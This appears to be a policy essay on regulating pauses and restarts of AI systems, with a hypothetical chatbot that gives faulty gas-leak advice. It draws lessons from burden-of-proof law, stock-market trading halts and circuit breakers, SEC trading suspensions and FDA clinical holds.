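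A default-off rule works in much the same way, except that the developer escapes it by producing evidence rather than by striking a bargain. If every developer that passed a test would file the result, then a developer's silence suggests that it failed, and the regulator can treat *q* as closer to 0.77 than to 0.30. This requires an affordable test that the regulator trusts. Without one, a developer with a sound system cannot distinguish itself from one with a defective system, and the default penalizes both.

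Placing the burden of proof on the developer also affects what it does before anything goes wrong. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends rules that require firms to prove safety, partly because such rules make it clear that firms must research the risks of what they sell. A developer that expects to have to prove that a repair works will keep better logs and build its tests in advance.

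Wasil and colleagues would go further and require developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep each kind of risk below a threshold set by the regulator. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, but Feynman pointed out that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless the engineers completely understood the damage. Likewise, the heating company could not show that the chatbot was safe just because it had answered thousands of questions about gas before the first complaint.

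Their illustrative thresholds range from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, with no time period specified. A regulator that used 1 in 100,000 as the weekly limit for a system worth $2 million a week would in effect be assuming a loss of $200 billion. That may be reasonable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that runs a boiler helpline.

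The strictest threshold would also be hard to meet by testing alone. A system would have to pass the test described above eight independent times to lower the probability from 0.30 to below 1 in 100,000, and 57% of sound systems would fail at least once in eight tests. The developer would therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as an explanation of the fault and of why the repair removes it, which it could set out in a safety case.

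### The case for making the authority prove danger

Authorities also sometimes pause deployments by mistake or for political reasons. Kaplow argues that a demanding standard of proof is especially valuable where a government might use the law against its opponents, because officials can concentrate their resources on one target and may even fabricate evidence. If a government could switch off a company's main product on suspicion and then require the company to prove its innocence, it would have considerable power over what that company says and whom it works with.

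A high standard guards against abuse, but it would also let risky systems run. If the authority had to show that the chatbot was more likely than not to be dangerous, it would have to let the chatbot run at *q* = 0.30. Kaplow acknowledges that nobody can identify the abusive cases in advance, so the same high standard would have to apply to every case. For AI pauses, it seems better to keep the required probability low and guard against abuse in other ways, such as written reasons, a quick hearing and a judge who can see the evidence.

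Officials also have reasons to be slow. Kaplow lists embarrassment about exposed errors among the influences on enforcers. A mistaken restart can make the front page, but another month of long phone waits for customers is unlikely to make the news. An official who counts only a tenth of the lost benefit would use a limit of 0.004 and refuse to restart the chatbot even after it passed two tests. Under a default-off rule, such an official can keep the system off by not answering. Requiring the authority to justify each renewal at least forces it to make a decision and explain it.

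Long pauses can discourage companies from reporting faults. Suppose the heating company's developer finds the gas fault first and expects reporting it to lead to a six-week pause costing $12 million. If one in five hidden faults is discovered, hiding the fault is cheaper unless discovery would cost more than $60 million. Kaplow calls such cases "mixed" because the decision affects both what happens next and how people behave beforehand. The best standard is then a weighted average of the standards each purpose would require. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own faults might therefore accept a slightly higher *q* from a company that reported a fault promptly than from one that hid it.

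The best-known objection to putting the whole burden of proof on developers comes from the debate over the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible danger before anyone has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak versions, under which uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, but rejects the strong version, which prohibits an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance because there are risks whether or not regulators prohibit the activity. Pausing a chatbot, for example, can be dangerous if it was someone's only source of advice about a gas leak at night. Taken literally, the strong version would forbid both restarting the chatbot and leaving it off.

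Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the danger in front of them. They dislike losses more than they value equivalent gains, and they judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Anyone deciding on a restart has just read an incident report, so they are likely to overestimate *q* and underestimate *B*. Writing down all three numbers before the hearing would help correct for this.

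However, his objection applies to a rule that ignores *B*, and a burden on the developer need not ignore it. Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what the party with the burden has to show. A developer will almost never be able to prove that there is no appreciable risk, but it can show that *q* is below 0.04 with two good tests, though this is still demanding.

US law offers a limited starting point. Section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, normally puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an order. This provision, which was at issue in *Greenwich Collieries*, also requires reliable, probative and substantial evidence for any sanction. An agency asking for a suspension would normally be the proponent, as would a developer asking for the suspension to end. But under section 556(a), these rules apply only to formal hearings required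 by the Act's rulemaking and adjudication provisions. A regulator that suspends a chatbot by letter may never hold such a hearing, so a drafter should write the burdens into the pause rule.

### Splitting the burden

Both sides have good arguments, and the obvious compromise is for the authority to justify the stop and any renewal, and for the developer to prove that the repair works. Other fields divide the burden in similar ways. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard of proof* (2014), which covers US aviation, requires the agency to prove that someone broke the rules, but anyone who makes a request or seeks an order must prove the case for it. The *Burden of proof* rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, puts the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise.

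For the chatbot, the regulator would have to identify the hazard and show that *q* was above 0.04 when it issued the order. A few transcripts of dangerous advice would probably be enough. The developer could apply to have the order lifted early by showing that *q* had fallen below 0.04. If the developer didn't apply, the regulator would have to show at the expiry date that *q* was still above 0.04 to extend the order. Each side would mostly have to prove things it is in a position to know, since the regulator receives complaints from many companies' customers and the developer has the model.

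If the two sides face different standards on the same question, the outcome can depend on timing alone. Suppose the regulator has to show at renewal that the danger is more likely than not to remain, while a developer seeking early release has to be 96% sure that it has gone. After one passed test, *q* is 0.087, and neither side can meet its standard. The chatbot then stays off if the developer applies on day 29 but comes back if the developer waits for the order to expire on day 30, although nothing about the chatbot has changed. The rule should use the same limit for both decisions, so that the burden of proof decides only the cases that fall almost exactly on that limit.

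Requiring a developer to prove that it repaired a fault also fails when there was never a fault. The order should therefore let the developer show that the hazard is absent, for whatever reason, and challenge the original stop separately. A repair can also create new faults. After retraining, the chatbot may give excellent advice about gas leaks but worse advice about carbon monoxide, which the regulator had no reason to mention in its order. The developer should have to show that the repair has not made the chatbot's other safety advice worse.

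The split can also fail if the first order expires before testing is finished. If a proper test takes six weeks and the order lasts four, the regulator will have to argue for renewal without the results. The first order should last at least as long as the slowest necessary test, or the regulator should be able to renew it once because the test is still running.

The hardest case is a fault that nobody can explain. The developer can't prove a repair because it doesn't know what to repair, and the regulator can keep renewing the pause by citing the same incident report. Reducing the possible harm may work better than arguing about *q*. Restoring the chatbot for everyone but sending every question about gas to a human might cut *L* from $50 million to $5 million and *B* only from $2 million to $1.8 million. The limit would rise from 0.04 to 0.36, and the chatbot could return at *q* = 0.30 without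 passing any tests. Restoring it for a random 5% of customers would not be enough by itself, because that would cut both the benefit and the harm by 95% and leave the limit at 0.04.

When a developer pauses its own system, no outside authority shares the burden of proof. The company can still divide that burden internally by having the product team prove to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date that the system has been repaired. That person should be able to keep the system off, but should have to give written reasons.

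## Restarting on a timer: what trading halts show

Stock exchanges have restarted trading on timers for decades and have revised the rules several times after seeing how prices behaved. A modern trading halt has a minimum length, but most halted stocks must also pass a test before trading resumes.

### How one stock stops and restarts

US exchanges wrote the LULD Plan after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within one afternoon. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, reprints the current text in *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges' own rulebooks contain the detailed rules for reopening. The SEC describes NYSE Arca's rules in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2017). The exchanges designed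 the main limits to be the same across exchanges.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $50 over the past five minutes.

1. A central computer sets a band of 5% either side of the average, from $47.50 to $52.50, and nobody may trade outside it. For most smaller companies the band is 10%.
2. Bad news arrives, and the lowest price that any seller is asking falls to $47.50. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues with a new band.
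3. Otherwise the listing exchange, the one where the company has its main listing, declares a five-minute pause. Nobody can trade the stock on any market, but traders can still post bids and offers for others to see.
4. After five minutes, the listing exchange tries to hold an auction, which sets one price for everybody. The price has to be between $45.12 (5% below the edge of the old band) and $52.50. There must also be nobody left over who wants to buy or sell at any price and cannot.
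5. If the auction would produce a price of $43, the exchange doesn't hold it. It extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the bottom limit to about $42.75, so $43 is now acceptable.
6. The exchange can repeat this as often as it needs to. If buyers would pay only $30, the stock would stay paused for about 35 minutes.

Until 2017, under the version of the rule described in the first section, other markets could start trading the stock ten minutes after the pause began, even if the listing exchange had found no price. The SEC approved the removal of this provision in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), published in the Federal Register. A pause now normally ends only when the listing exchange reports a reopening price. The stock therefore stays paused by default, but restarting trading requires a successful auction rather than an official's approval.

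Other markets may restart the stock without an auction only if the listing exchange's own systems break down, and no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. For the first 30 seconds after such a restart, the price band is three times its usual width. The exchanges thus decided in advance what should happen if the body that runs the test cannot run it, a question many default-off rules leave open.

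An exchange earns fees from trading, so it has a reason to reopen quickly, but it cannot loosen the price limits on reopening during a halt because SEC-approved rules set them. The SEC took action against NYSE Arca in 2018 partly because the exchange applied price limits to its reopening auctions that were not in its written rules. A developer that tests its own paused system could bind itself in the same way by publishing in advance the standard the system must meet.

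An automatic test also needs somebody to check that it ran. In January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold its opening auctions for many stocks. According to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE 9M for Opening Auction Glitch*, the exchange took nearly 90 minutes to understand the full extent of the problem. Trading began anyway, 84 of the stocks were paused, and the exchanges eventually cancelled thousands of trades.

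### Other halts and their conditions

A separate set of rules, the market-wide circuit breakers, stops trading in all US stocks when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* gives the levels as 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. Under the SEC's rules, each of the two lower levels can stop the market only once a day, so trading continues if the index recovers and then falls by 7% again.

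Exchanges also halt single stocks while a company announces important news. These halts have no time limit and last until the exchange releases the stock. Nasdaq used to reopen these stocks with no limit on the price, but the SEC approved limits in its *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Equity 4* (2025). The limits start at 10% above and below the last price, or $1 if that is more, because some news, such as news about a drug trial, can justify a large and immediate change. If a $100 stock would reopen at $122, it would stay closed under the first limits of $90 and $110 and the second limits of $80 and $120. The third limits, $60 and $140, would let it trade about ten minutes after the first order-taking period began.

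| Halt | Shortest length | What must happen before trading resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pause | 5 minutes | An auction price within limits that start at 5% and widen on the side where the price is out of range |
| Market-wide, 7% or 13% fall | 15 minutes | For each stock, an auction price within limits that start at 5% on both sides |
| Market-wide, 20% fall | Rest of the day | The next trading day begins |
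| Nasdaq news halt | None; then 5 minutes of taking orders | Nasdaq decides to release the stock, and the auction price is within limits that start at 10% |
| Overnight halt | Rest of the night session | The night session ends |

The last row describes a rule that the SEC approved in August 2026, in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), for overnight trading that exchanges planned to begin on 6 December. There are no automatic pauses at night, but if the listing exchange halts a stock, the stock cannot reopen before 4 a.m. The exchanges explained in their filing with the SEC that too few people would be trading at night for an auction to produce a reliable price, and that they did not yet know enough to design another method. They preferred to keep a halted stock closed until they could test its price more reliably.

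### Whether a halt calms the market

The usual justification for a halt is that traders need time to think. If so, trading afterwards should be calmer than it would have been without the halt. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, so they compare halted stocks with similar ones that kept trading.

In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared each halt with a "pseudohalt", a period of uninterrupted trading that matched the halt in time of day, length and size of price change. On the first full day of trading after a real halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but the extra volume lasted into the third day. Newspaper coverage explained some of the difference.

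This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that halting trading is calming in itself, though the matching cannot be perfect because exchange officials chose which stocks to halt. They may have picked those with the most confusing news, which would have been volatile anyway. Higher volume is also not clearly harmful, since people who could not trade during the halt still wanted to.

Trading seems to resume more smoothly when traders can learn more during a halt. In *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (2002), William Christie, Shane Corwin and Jeffrey Harris compared two ways of reopening after company news. Some stocks reopened the same day after five minutes in which dealers could post prices but not trade. The gap between buying and selling prices then more than doubled, and volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. Other stocks reopened the next morning after 90 minutes of posting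 prices. Their gap hardly changed, and their volatility rose much less. The researchers attributed the difference to the information traders received before the restart. But traders in the second group also had all night to read the news, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the posted prices.

The more recent *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, examined Nasdaq orders around the single-stock pauses introduced after the Flash Crash. Pauses tended to break a run of falling or rising prices and helped the market find a new price. But volatility and trading costs rose afterwards, so Hautsch and Horvath found no cooling-off effect.

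These results suggest specifying what people will do while an AI system is paused, as well as how long the pause will last. If a chatbot is off for two weeks and its developer publishes nothing, its customers will know no more when it returns.

### A day of repeated pauses

US stocks opened much lower on 24 August 2015 after a sharp fall in Chinese shares. An SEC staff study counted 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. The pauses affected only a few hundred stocks and funds, so trading in many of them stopped several times. Most of those affected were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

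A fund could be paused without being defective. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy traced the pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of people willing to take the other side. Funds whose prices normally followed the S&P 500 closely were more likely to be paused.

The reopening rules probably made things worse. On NYSE Arca, a security priced above $50 could then reopen at most 3% from its last price. Suppose a fund fell from $100 to $95 and paused when buyers would pay only $80. It could reopen at about $92, with many people still trying to sell. It would soon hit the bottom of its new band and pause again, reopen at about $85, and pause a third time before it reached $80. Some buyers would have paid $92 or $85 in the meantime. In its 2018 order, the SEC noted that, because of the limits, prices may have been unable to adjust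 after a reopening without triggering more pauses.

Under the current rules, the same fund would pause once, for about 15 minutes, and reopen at $80. The change lengthens the first pause to avoid a second. It also stops other markets from restarting after ten minutes, when they could have begun trading before anyone had worked out a sensible price. The exchanges expected these changes to reduce repeated pauses, and the SEC accepted their reasoning before the new system had been used.

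The LULD Plan started as a pilot in 2013. The exchanges proposed making it permanent, with a procedure for periodic review, in the amendment published in the Federal Register as *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). An AI regulator that has to guess at its first restart rule could likewise set a review date for it and collect data on how often restarted systems have to stop again.

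### China, March 2020 and the rush to sell

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7%, the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5% shortly after lunch. Within a few minutes of trading resuming, it was down 7%. On 7 January, both stops came within the first half-hour of the morning. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

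The US system fared better in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus pandemic caused four market-wide halts. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a stockbroker's guide, dates them to 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. All four were at the 7% level. The index fell further on some of those days, closing 12% down on 16 March, but it never reached the second level at 13%. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. The SEC made the system permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

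Both countries stopped trading for 15 minutes, so the length of the halt does not explain the difference. When China's market reopened, a further fall of only two percentage points would close it for the day, so anyone who needed to sell on 7 January had good reason to do it immediately. In the US, the next halt was six points away. The comparison has limits, because Chinese investors were also worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and the US halts coincided with emergency measures by the central bank.

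Economists call this rush a "magnet effect". People who fear that a halt will trap them sell early, which brings the halt closer. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing built a fuller model in which volatility rises steeply as the price nears the limit, making a halt more likely. They found supporting evidence in market data. They also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation.

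The evidence from actual markets is less uniform. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues studied Taiwan's stock market, where each stock had a daily limit on its price changes. They found strong evidence that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but only weak evidence for the lower one. Fear of being unable to sell would suggest a stronger effect near the lower limit.

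An AI pause could have a magnet effect if users can see it coming and gain by acting first. If a developer announces that it will suspend a model on Friday, both customers and people misusing the model may run a month's work through it on Thursday. A sudden pause avoids this but gives safety-critical customers no time to switch to a fallback. The developer could warn those customers privately, or cap everyone's use at its normal level until the pause begins.

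### When the SEC suspends a stock

The SEC can also stop trading because it doubts what investors have been told. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets it suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days, without a hearing or proof of fraud, if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require it. A typical case is a tiny company whose share price has soared after anonymous promoters made claims about it online. The suspension expires automatically, even if the SEC has learned nothing new.

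For years, the SEC avoided the time limit by issuing one suspension order after another. Beginning in November 1973, it suspended trading in a mining company, Canadian Javelin, for more than a year, and it later began a second series of orders. A shareholder, Samuel Sloan, challenged the practice, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could not issue a series of suspensions based on a single set of circumstances. A different section of the law allowed longer suspensions after notice and a hearing, and that section would have had little purpose if the SEC could keep renewing the short ones.

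The SEC had argued that it needed to protect investors for as long as the danger lasted. That concern is reasonable, and ten days is often too short to investigate a company. The Court answered that an agency that wants more time must use the procedure that gives the other side a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would be more permissive, since the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing a final order based on new findings. A drafter who borrows the SEC's short suspension should decide what the authority may do if its investigation is unfinished on the last day, or officials may invent a practice like the one in *Sloan*.

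When an SEC trading suspension expires, stocks listed on an exchange can normally trade again at once. But under a 2026 rule described in PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq's New Rule*, Nasdaq may use the suspension as a reason to consider removing the company from the exchange. It may also ask the company for information and keep the stock halted while it waits. A time-limited SEC suspension can therefore lead to an open-ended Nasdaq halt.

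Most suspended stocks trade "over the counter", meaning through brokers instead of an exchange. SEC Rule 15c2-11 generally prohibits a broker from publishing a price for such a stock until the broker has reviewed current information about the company and has a reasonable basis for believing it is accurate. Brokers can usually skip this step for a stock that other brokers are already quoting, but a suspension interrupts the quotes. Before they can resume, a broker has to do a new review and file a form with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, and no broker is required to do this. Shareholders may still be able to sell in the meantime, but without published prices they may struggle to find a buyer or get a fair price.

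The order expires by default, but ordinary trading returns only after a broker takes an affirmative step. The broker expects to profit from the stock and can get into trouble for vouching for bad information. The SEC would have to spend public money to take that step itself, and the company may be dishonest.

A similar arrangement could work for AI systems that reach the public through deployers. A regulator's order against a diagnostic tool might expire after 30 days, but each hospital would have to obtain and review the developer's account of the fault before using the tool again. This would suit hospitals that have staff who can judge the evidence, but it would be much less useful for a small business that cannot test the model. The broker's example also suggests that a safe system may never return if reviewing the evidence costs more than the system is worth to any one deployer. Deployers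 could share the cost of a single review.

### When the trading program is at fault

All of these rules are based on the assumption that trading systems work and that traders need time, better information or a better price. That assumption fails when a trading program is broken.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, switched on new trading software. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, which still held an old, unused program. That server ran the old program and began sending unintended orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. Meanwhile, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This set off the old program on those servers too,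 and the losses grew faster.

A timer would not have helped. If Knight had stopped all eight servers at 9:35 and restarted them at 9:40, the old program would still have been installed. The staff also attempted the repair on a live system without understanding the fault. Stopping the servers first would have given them time to find out which one was responsible.

Rules for faulty trading programs require a person to decide whether to restart them. An EU regulation on computerised trading, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires firms to limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat automatically. Once a strategy reaches the limit, the system must shut down "until re-enabled by a designated staff member". On Nasdaq's options market, a firm that uses the exchange's kill switch to cancel its orders cannot send new ones until it has asked Nasdaq by voice and Nasdaq's staff have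 restored its access. The staff do this without being able to inspect the firm's code.

Neither rule specifies what the person must know before approving the restart. An employee could turn the system back on just because it was profitable the day before. For an AI system, the rule should require the person to record what caused the fault and what has changed since, or to explain why the system is safe to run without that knowledge.

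A mistaken stop can also take time to undo. In March 2015, NYSE Arca accidentally halted trading in 134 securities on every exchange. The SEC found that NYSE Arca lifted the halt after about 20 minutes but needed roughly another two hours to resume its own trading. Even when everyone agrees there was never a hazard, operators may need a procedure for restarting the system safely.

### Which AI pauses resemble a trading halt

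The closest match to a trading halt is a pause caused by a temporary outside surge. If attackers are flooding a chatbot with malicious requests, the developer could pause it for an hour and then check whether the flood has ended. If requests are still far above normal, the pause continues for another hour. The developer can measure the volume of requests quickly and choose the limit beforehand. As with any fading hazard, a timer is suitable only if the surge did not also expose a lasting defect.

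Groups of AI agents can behave even more like a market. Suppose two retailers use agents to set prices, and each agent raises its price in response to the other's. A pause would let the retailers notice that a $20 toaster now costs $900 and change the agents' instructions. If they restart both agents with the same instructions, the prices will climb again. A price limit on the restart would catch the mistake, as a stock's new price band does, but would not fix the instructions.

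That second line of defence is a large part of why timers are tolerable in markets. A stock that reopens too early can pause again after 15 seconds at the edge of its band, so a mistaken restart usually does little harm. For the heating company's chatbot, a week of bad gas advice costs $50 million. If a monitor could detect the fault and switch the chatbot off within an hour, a mistaken restart would cost about $0.3 million. Even with a 30% chance that the fault remained, the expected loss would be about $90,000, against a 70% chance of restoring a service worth $2 million a week. But a monitor is unlikely to be that quick, because the first sign of bad advice about a gas leak may be an explosion. Like a faulty trading program, the chatbot has a lasting defect, so it should restart only with a named person's approval.

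A pause based on an unconfirmed suspicion is more like an SEC trading suspension. A short order gives the authority time to investigate without having to prove its case on the first day, and the expiry date protects the developer if the suspicion proves unfounded. The authority also needs a way to impose a longer pause, after a hearing, if the evidence supports one.

The LULD Plan also has a useful provision for pauses whose cause is still unclear. During a five-minute pause, the listing exchange can declare a regulatory halt, which stops the stock from reopening on the ordinary schedule. An AI developer could do the same by having its monitoring software start a one-hour pause and giving an engineer the power to convert it into a default-off pause. The engineer would have to be on duty and able to read the logs within the hour. If nobody is available at night, the pause should last until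 morning.

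## Restarting by approval: what clinical holds show

When a pause lasts until somebody approves a restart, its length depends on how quickly that person decides and what evidence they need. FDA officials have made such decisions about drug trials for decades under written rules. A company may begin a new trial if the agency doesn't object, but once the agency imposes a clinical hold, the company may not continue until the agency agrees.

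### From application to hold

Before testing a new drug on people, the company or researcher running the trial, called the sponsor, files an application describing the drug and the planned trials. Under part 312 of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the sponsor may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency allows it, unless the agency imposes a hold. Another part of the eCFR sets a similar 30-day wait for medical devices.

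FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's drug centre, requires staff to review every new application within the 30 days, so an application that gets no response should still have been reviewed. Staff can hold an early trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the briefing document for those doctors is misleading. They can also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if it wrongly excludes men or women who could still have children, and a later trial if its design clearly cannot meet the trial's objectives.

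The FDA can also put a trial on hold if the application doesn't contain enough data to assess the risk, even without evidence that the drug is dangerous. The sponsor therefore has the burden of production from the beginning. An AI regulator with the same power could pause a system because its developer had kept no logs.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA staff must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. According to FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000), most potential holds are resolved at this stage, particularly those about inadequate patient monitoring. If that fails, an official can order the hold by telephone with a brief explanation. FDA must then send a full written explanation within 30 days, and the drug centre's letter must also list the steps the sponsor has to take to end the hold.

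A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops one trial or part of one. In a trial of lorigerlimab, a drug for gynaecological cancers, four patients had serious safety events and one died. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*, the FDA barred new patients but let those already in the trial continue taking the drug. Existing patients may have more to lose from stopping than new ones from not starting. Similarly, a regulator could stop a developer from selling an AI diagnostic tool to more hospitals while letting those that depend on it keep using it under closer supervision.

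The lorigerlimab hold began as a voluntary pause. The developer, MacroGenics, stopped enrolling patients and told the FDA, which then imposed a hold. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), a procedure for the centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, lets staff skip the usual attempt to resolve the problem with the sponsor when the sponsor has reported its own safety stop. Once a hold is in place, the sponsor needs the agency's permission to restart.

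### How a hold ends

To end a hold, the sponsor must send the FDA a "complete response", which addresses every problem in the hold letter. The agency's drug centre distinguishes addressing a problem from resolving it. A sponsor that defends its starting dose with a weak argument has addressed the problem, so the agency must reply, but it will probably continue the hold.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to give a written decision, with reasons, within 30 days of a request to lift a hold. The agency starts counting only when it has a complete response, and its own staff decide whether the response is complete. The drug centre has to tell a sponsor within 14 days that something is missing, while the vaccine and gene therapy centre allows itself 30. If the sponsor sends more data during the review, the reviewers may start a new 30-day period. An overloaded agency could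 therefore meet its deadlines by judging responses incomplete.

The FDA can lift the hold, replace it with a partial one or continue it. The regulation allows a restart when the sponsor corrects the deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that the trial can proceed. The second route covers cases where the suspected hazard turns out not to have existed.

If the FDA misses its deadline, the hold stays in place, and staff telephone the sponsor to explain the delay and record the reason. The agency aimed to answer 75% of complete responses on time in fiscal year 1998 and 90% from 1999 to 2002.

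The director of the reviewing division both imposes and lifts holds, and in the drug centre cannot delegate either decision. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration, starting with the same division. It can also take procedural complaints to an ombudsman and request a meeting with managers about scientific disputes. It may suggest that the FDA consult outside experts, but the agency can decline. The regulation sets no deadline for resolving these disputes and provides no independent judge. AI rules modelled on this procedure should probably add a deadline and an independent judge, since an official who ordered a pause may be reluctant to admit that it was unnecessary.

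The effect of silence changes several times over the life of an application.

| Situation | What happens if the person due to act does nothing |
|---|---|
| The FDA has received an ordinary new application | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| The FDA has ordered a hold, and the sponsor has not answered | The trial stays stopped |
| The sponsor has filed a complete response | The trial stays stopped, even if the FDA misses its deadline |
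| The application is inactive, and the sponsor has filed a new plan | The trial may resume after 30 days |
| The FDA has proposed to terminate the application | The application ends if the sponsor does not reply within 30 days |

The FDA can make an application inactive when all its trials have been on hold for a year, and can propose terminating it after five years of inactivity. Many default-off rules lack such a way to close abandoned cases.

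Read literally, the FDA's rule for inactive applications conflicts with its rule for holds. Under the first, a sponsor whose trial was on hold for a year could file a new plan and restart 30 days later if the agency doesn't object, while the second requires the agency's permission before any restart. FDA staff would presumably notice the old hold and impose another. Anyone drafting a separate procedure for dormant cases should state that the original suspension still applies.

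### Why silence is enough to start but not to restart

The difference makes sense given what the FDA knows at each point. With a new application, the agency has no particular concern about the sponsor, and more than nine in ten applications proceed without a hold. When it imposes a hold, it has identified a specific problem, and most problems with a drug or a trial plan don't go away on their own.

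If FDA staff failed to open 100 new applications, about nine trials would begin that the agency, at its usual rate, would have stopped. If they failed to open 100 responses to holds and silence counted as approval, 100 trials would restart in which the agency had already found a fault, and it would not know how many sponsors had corrected the fault.

When the clock starts also matters. For a new trial, the 30 days begin once the sponsor has submitted a plan that reviewers can examine. A timer that started on the date of a hold would measure only the time since someone found the problem, and the sponsor might not have begun to fix it.

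Requiring approval after a hold also takes relatively little work, because there are far fewer holds than applications. An AI regulator could likewise let developers release ordinary updates a set period after notifying it, but require them to get its approval before restoring a system it had suspended.

Emergency research on patients who cannot give informed consent, such as unconscious people, is an important exception to starting by silence. The sponsor needs the FDA's written authorisation before such a trial can begin. The patients cannot protect themselves by refusing, so an official has to decide. Many people whom an AI system could harm are in a similar position, such as the neighbours of a customer who gets bad advice about a gas leak. That is a reason to be more careful with approval by silence for AI, even for a first release.

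### How often holds happen and how long they last

FDA staff tracked all 1,410 first applications that the drug centre received in fiscal year 2013. The centre put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. It released 64 of the 125 within a year, after a median of 111 days.

That median leaves out the 61 applications that did not come off hold during the year, some of which may never have come off. For all 125, the median is the 63rd-fastest release, which was the second-slowest of the year. The slowest took 341 days. The typical wait was therefore longer than 111 days and may have been close to 11 months. Reports on how long AI pauses last should include the systems that are still off, because counting only those that returned makes the process look faster than it is.

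Sponsors probably accounted for much of the delay. If the agency answered complete responses within 30 days, a sponsor that succeeded on its first attempt after 111 days had spent about 81 of them waiting for the hold letter and preparing its response. A shorter review deadline would not have reduced that time.

Most of the holds were about missing or inadequate preparation. Questions about the trial plan contributed to 67 holds, product quality to 60 and animal testing to 39, and some applications had several problems. Of the 67 holds involving the trial plan, 62 arose because the plan lacked safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving a patient the drug, rather than from harm seen in people who had taken it. Seven applications lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section.

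These figures are an imperfect guide to restarting an AI system, because the trials had not yet begun. Much of the evidence on cancer drugs has the same limitation. The FDA examined 956 products for which sponsors had applied between 2014 and 2017 and found that it had put 75 (about 8%) on hold. Two thirds of those holds came before the first trial began.

*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) covers 39 holds on cancer drugs that became public between 2016 and 2021. The 29 holds over toxic effects took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the seven over manufacturing took a median of 108 days. A drug that has hurt somebody may therefore return sooner than one with a production problem, perhaps because a sponsor can lower a dose faster than it can change a factory. But with only seven manufacturing holds, the difference could easily be chance.

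Clinical holds over toxic effects reduced the market value of small and medium-sized companies by a median of 15%, but the median effect on large companies was zero. A small AI developer with one product may likewise be less able to survive a pause than a large competitor, even if both have the same fault and the regulator treats them identically.

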